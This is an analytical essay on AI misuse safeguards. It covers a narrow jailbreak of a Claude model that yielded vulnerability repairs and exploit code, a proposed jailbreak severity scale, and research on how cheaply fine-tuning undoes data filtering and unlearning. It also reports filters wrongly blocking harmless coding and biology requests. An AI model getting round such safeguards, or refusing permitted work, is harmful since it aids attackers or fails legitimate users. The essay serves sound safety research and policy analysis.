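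This is a close case under Anthropic's own rules. In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic classes the repair of "simple or already identified vulnerabilities" as benign, but it wants to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find. The repairs in Amazon's test, at least, were of the kind Anthropic permits, and nobody has published evidence on whether the jailbreak could also enable the kind of discovery Anthropic wants to block.

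The exploit code is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had written exploit code in one case, but still described the whole episode as routine defensive work. Yet exploit development is on Anthropic's own list of high-risk activities that Fable 5's filters should block, so the filters had failed, even if the failure did little harm.

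So Anthropic's defence is convincing about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but plausible and unproven about what a more ambitious attacker could have obtained in the same way.

### Narrow jailbreaks as grounds for action

Anthropic also argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people can use. Every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses, so Anthropic believes applying that standard consistently would stop nearly all releases of leading models. This is a strong objection to treating any jailbreak as proof that a release was unsafe.

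Before this dispute, Anthropic had relied on the distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks since 2025 for biological weapons, which take many answers to build. A jailbreak's breadth is a less reliable guide to its danger in cybersecurity, where a single answer that reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software could do great damage, even if the jailbreak never works on anything else.

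The later evidence on Fable 5 fits Anthropic's account of its safeguards reasonably well. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak when it restored the model, and FAR.AI's tests in July found none. These findings don't answer the question about narrow but dangerous jailbreaks, which neither was designed to settle.

### The repair and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. It also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

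The 99% figure applies to one technique and doesn't measure how well the filter handles variations. Timm and colleagues found that blocked techniques often work again in a new form.

Fable 5 sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found in Amazon's test. An attacker who wants only those results can still get them. The filter only stops an attacker from using Fable 5 to find something Opus 4.8 couldn't. The repair therefore improves security only if the jailbreak could have provided more than Amazon demonstrated, and Anthropic denied that it could.

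Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though its post gives no figure for the increase. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model returned, some users complained that coding tasks had become more restricted and that the model wouldn't answer basic biology questions.

Moussouris warned in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. This overstated the difficulty of a fix, since the filter does block the reported technique, but the warning about defenders was largely right. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. Attackers, meanwhile, can use open-weight and foreign models.

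In September, Anthropic reported that the next version, Fable 5.1, wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5 had at launch. Its safeguards were still more likely to activate than those on Claude Opus 5.

### A scale for severity

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

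CNAS had proposed its own criteria on 26 June, four days before Anthropic announced its draft. Each has four axes, and they overlap considerably.

| Question | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Unlocks: how dangerous the help is, and whether it was already available |
| How widely does it work? | Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on | Universality: whether it works for one prompt, one field or several |
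| How much work is left? | Ease of weaponization: the effort and skill needed to turn it into an attack | No separate axis |
| How long a task can it support? | No separate axis | Depth: a single exchange, a conversation or a long task done by an agent |
| Who can get it? | Discoverability: how easily an attacker can find it | Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it |

On Anthropic's scale, assessors add the scores on the four axes to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. For example, they can raise it for a single very serious output, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. This partly corrects the emphasis on breadth in Anthropic's argument against the recall.

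Capability gain matters more than the other axes, because a score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same output today would score zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

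This comparison makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw one model, because withdrawal won't stop attackers who can get the same help elsewhere. The uplift model also uses it. But it can understate the overall danger. As each company's models improve, a jailbreak of any one of them adds less to what attackers already have, so the jailbreak's score falls while attackers' total ability rises. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss had the same problem.

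The rule about zero also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak, the capability gain was zero, so the jailbreak would be CJS-0 however easy it was to find and use. Someone who thought the jailbreak might have unlocked more would dispute the capability score, and scores on the other axes could not settle the disagreement. The capability score depends on how hard assessors try to get dangerous help through the jailbreak and which tasks they choose. An assessor who tried only Amazon's tasks would under-elicit the jailbreak and score it too low.

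Anthropic is an interested party. It drafted the scale after losing access to its own market over a jailbreak it considered trivial, and low scores would help it keep future models available. That doesn't make the criteria wrong, and CNAS, which has no model to sell, also treats already available abilities as less serious. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency assess each attack by reproducing it, trying variations and comparing the results across companies' models. Testing variations would help with the weakness in Anthropic's comparison, provided the testers also used tasks that weaker models can't do.

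Resilient Cyber's independent commentary *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) urges security practitioners to pay close attention to the proposed scale. It looks for lessons in two decades of scoring software flaws, including with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A software flaw usually stays the same until someone repairs it, but what a jailbreak unlocks depends on the model behind the filter. If Anthropic put a stronger model behind the same filters, a jailbreak that had scored CJS-0 could become serious without changing.

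## Whether a missing ability stays missing after release

A developer tests a model at one time and with certain tools, but people may use the model for years with whatever else they can find. A new tool, a new set of documents or a better way of working can make an inability claim false even if nobody changes the model. Whether the claim was wrong from the start depends on what "cannot" meant, and it can refer to any of five things:

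1. The model alone, answering from what it learned in training.
2. The model with tools and documents, such as a search engine or a folder of scientific papers.
3. The model after further training by someone who has the weights or can use a fine-tuning service.
4. The model combined with other models, which may have abilities it lacks.
5. A person working with any of these.

A model that fails at a task with tools will almost certainly fail without them, so the claim that it can't do the task with tools is stronger than the claim that it can't do it alone. Claims about what people can't do with the model don't fit this pattern. A novice may fail to get good answers that the model could give, but can also do physical work, perhaps in a laboratory, which the model can't.

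### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

A model that has never read about a subject shouldn't know much about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how long such ignorance lasts when someone tries to undo it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed material relevant to biological weapons from the text.

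To filter the text, the researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on such subjects, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A weaker filter used a second model to recheck the flagged documents from the final phase and removed about 5% of that phase. The two-stage filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

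O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Many were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version that doesn't show the choices together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge hadn't declined.

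The researchers then acted as an attacker who has the weights, fine-tuning the filtered models on the same 24,453 documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Protections added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as the best of those protections.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous material when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. The claim that these models lacked the ability was therefore true of the models alone, even after a good deal of further training, but false once they had the right documents. None of the defences tested, alone or together, stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

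O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a document can also read it, so the model may add little. This is reasonable when the document is a single abstract, but less so when the person needs help to understand and combine a hundred papers.

These were also weak models. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered version scored about 50% on the public test, and a more capable model might work out more from the text left after filtering. A filter can also have very little effect, as OpenAI's apparently did on gpt-oss.

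Filtering training data seems to keep a model from learning dangerous facts, but not from complying with harmful requests. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering can support a claim that a model is unable to do something, but it can't replace refusal training.

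### Why unlearning often only hides knowledge

A developer that has already trained its model can try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles the internal signals that a dangerous topic produces. It worked about as well against ordinary questions as filtering did.

The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia text that had nothing to do with weapons. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the models trained on filtered data still lacked the dangerous knowledge. Unrelated articles can't teach a model virology, so the circuit-broken models must still have had the knowledge. Someone testing them before release could easily have concluded that they lacked it.

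Circuit breaking is still useful because it made the filtered models much worse at answering from a supplied abstract. This covered the main gap that filtering left, at least until someone fine-tuned the model.

### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Several groups followed up this work in 2026, most using a harmless subject in place of a dangerous one. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while leaving biology in. They removed individual medical tokens rather than whole documents, since a harmless document may contain a few revealing sentences.

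Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would have with about one seven-thousandth of the training compute. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both methods had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging for developers whose models are larger than these.

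In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they used some of those documents in one step that made the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would have to fine-tune the model on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

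| Model size (parameters) | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
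| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Unlearning added little to filtering at any model size. Suppression raised the attacker's work twentyfold in the largest model, to 2.09 million tokens, but that is only about 0.01% of the model's training data. These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two studies measured different things. A model may learn to predict medical prose long before it can answer hard questions about medicine.

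Protein language models learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text, and developers usually release their weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at AISI, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, and for the largest model this cost $47 to $79 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone could also undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

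That estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable documents. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle, because the documents and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But viral protein sequences are mostly public. How long a released model lacks the knowledge therefore depends more on how easily an attacker can get the missing data than on computing power. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for restricting data, since models trained on some virus families didn't readily become good at others.

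A developer may also want to keep a dangerous ability for trusted users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to direct much of what a model learns about a subject such as virology into a separate module, which the developer can remove. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the training data.

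If Anthropic could separate Claude Fable 5 from Claude Mythos 5 with modules instead of filters, jailbreaking the public version would unlock much less, though a thief who copied the full version would get the modules too. Roland and colleagues tested whether the missing ability could be recovered with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, and they expect an attacker with more data or computing power to recover part of it.

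For a model that anyone can download, an inability claim based on filtering should therefore include the cost of restoring the ability.

### Tools and other models

An AI agent may be able to run specialised scientific software for someone who lacks the expertise to use it. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on seven leading language models. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project.

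The agents could also operate two tools, one that predicts how viruses evade immunity and one that designs proteins, though most didn't do so reliably. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working without supervision. Giving them more biological detail didn't consistently help. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents may make such tools easier for non-experts to use. They cite a count of more than 1,100 biological tools released since 2019, so a test with today's tools is weak evidence of what a model could do with next year's.

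Other AI models can also supply abilities that a model lacks. Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe on its own. Researchers reported in January 2026 that harmless-looking outputs from a strong model can make a weaker open model more capable. A claim that an open model cannot do something therefore depends partly on what other companies release later, which the model's developer can neither test nor control.

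### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct way to test whether a model can help novices is to give it to them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, all participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

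Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: handling a pipette, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a laboratory virus and measuring RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three.

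With so few successes, the trial couldn't detect a moderate benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

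The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025. Active Site, which ran the trial, reads the result the same way in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* For comparison, forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* thought that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement.

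AI helped much more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The study reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little over threefold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score rose from 5% to 28%.

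One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill people get only by doing something. If that were the only cause, better models might not help novices much more. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports another cause, based on a review of the participants' chats and notebooks from the Active Site trial.

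They looked at the DNA task, which requires choosing the right pieces before any work at the bench. The original analysis recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials ordered the right ones. But many ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. That makes the success rate at the bench as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the first count.

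Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' bad advice was part of the problem, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. But they can't tell whether people with better advice would have failed later for some other reason, so finding out how much more the newer models help will require a new trial.

Such trials are slow. According to METR (2026), this trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Participants finished in August 2025 and Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, so the results described models that were more than six months old. METR thinks future trials could be faster, and that the cost is less of an obstacle than people assume because it is similar to the cost of developing a leading biology benchmark.

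### Novices with agents

In cybersecurity, a similar result went out of date within eight months. RAND gave people eight hours to work on capture-the-flag challenges with leading chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges, even among participants with some security background.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude write and run software by itself. With models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in less than an hour, and the whole set cost under $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

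The models were newer than those in the first study, and they worked as agents instead of chatbots. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, but anyone claiming that a model lacks an ability has to allow for both. A chatbot's user has to understand the advice and carry it out, and novices did this badly. An agent does most of that work itself, so the user's lack of skill is much less of a safeguard.

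In one case, an agent also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target system. This is a small, unplanned example of models achieving more together.

The challenges, like AISI's longer simulated attacks, had no active defenders. Agents also can't yet do a novice's manual work in a laboratory, which is a reason to expect claims about what a model can't do in biology to last longer than similar claims about hacking. The reanalysis of the DNA task suggests that the biology claims won't last indefinitely, because part of what held novices back was advice that has since improved.

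### Whether safety can belong to a model at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would say that both kinds of claim wrongly treat safety as a property of the model. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, they compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The message can be an ordinary email about a deadline. Only the page behind the link is malicious, and the model is never shown that page. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Likewise, most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary biology, so to guarantee that a model never helped, a developer would have to make it refuse all bioengineering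 requests.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that testers should look for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, rather than ask whether people can misuse a model, because the answer to that is always yes. Early warning would let others prepare defenses such as email scanners, which catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think outsiders should lead this work, since a developer that finds a danger it can't fix would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

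This is a strong argument against relying on refusals, which depend on the model recognising a harmful purpose, but it is weaker against inability claims. Phishing needs only an ability that every chatbot has and that is nearly always harmless, so the context determines whether it does harm. Other harms need much rarer abilities, which a model may lack in every realistic setting. GPT-2, for example, can't guide anyone through making a pathogen, whatever documents, tools or training a plausible attacker gives it.

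The essay accepts a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. It also allows that closed models may be safer in one respect, because a company can review an account's whole history and recognise a purpose that isn't clear from any single request.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples are now dated. They wrote that information about pathogens was already online and that the hard parts were other tasks, such as growing cells without killing them. In the 2025 trial, AI seemed to help novices most with growing cells. They also judged that open models added little cybersecurity risk in automated vulnerability detection. Agents have improved since then, which is a good reason to check that judgment again.

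A claim that a model lacks an ability in every realistic setting can become false after release, because what counts as realistic changes. The claim is easy to defend for GPT-2, and harder for a model that fails only because it lacks a document, a tool or a week of fine-tuning. A developer that makes this claim should state its test conditions, which documents, other models and users it considered, and when it will repeat the tests. If people can download the weights, the developer should also leave a margin for tools and models that don't exist yet.
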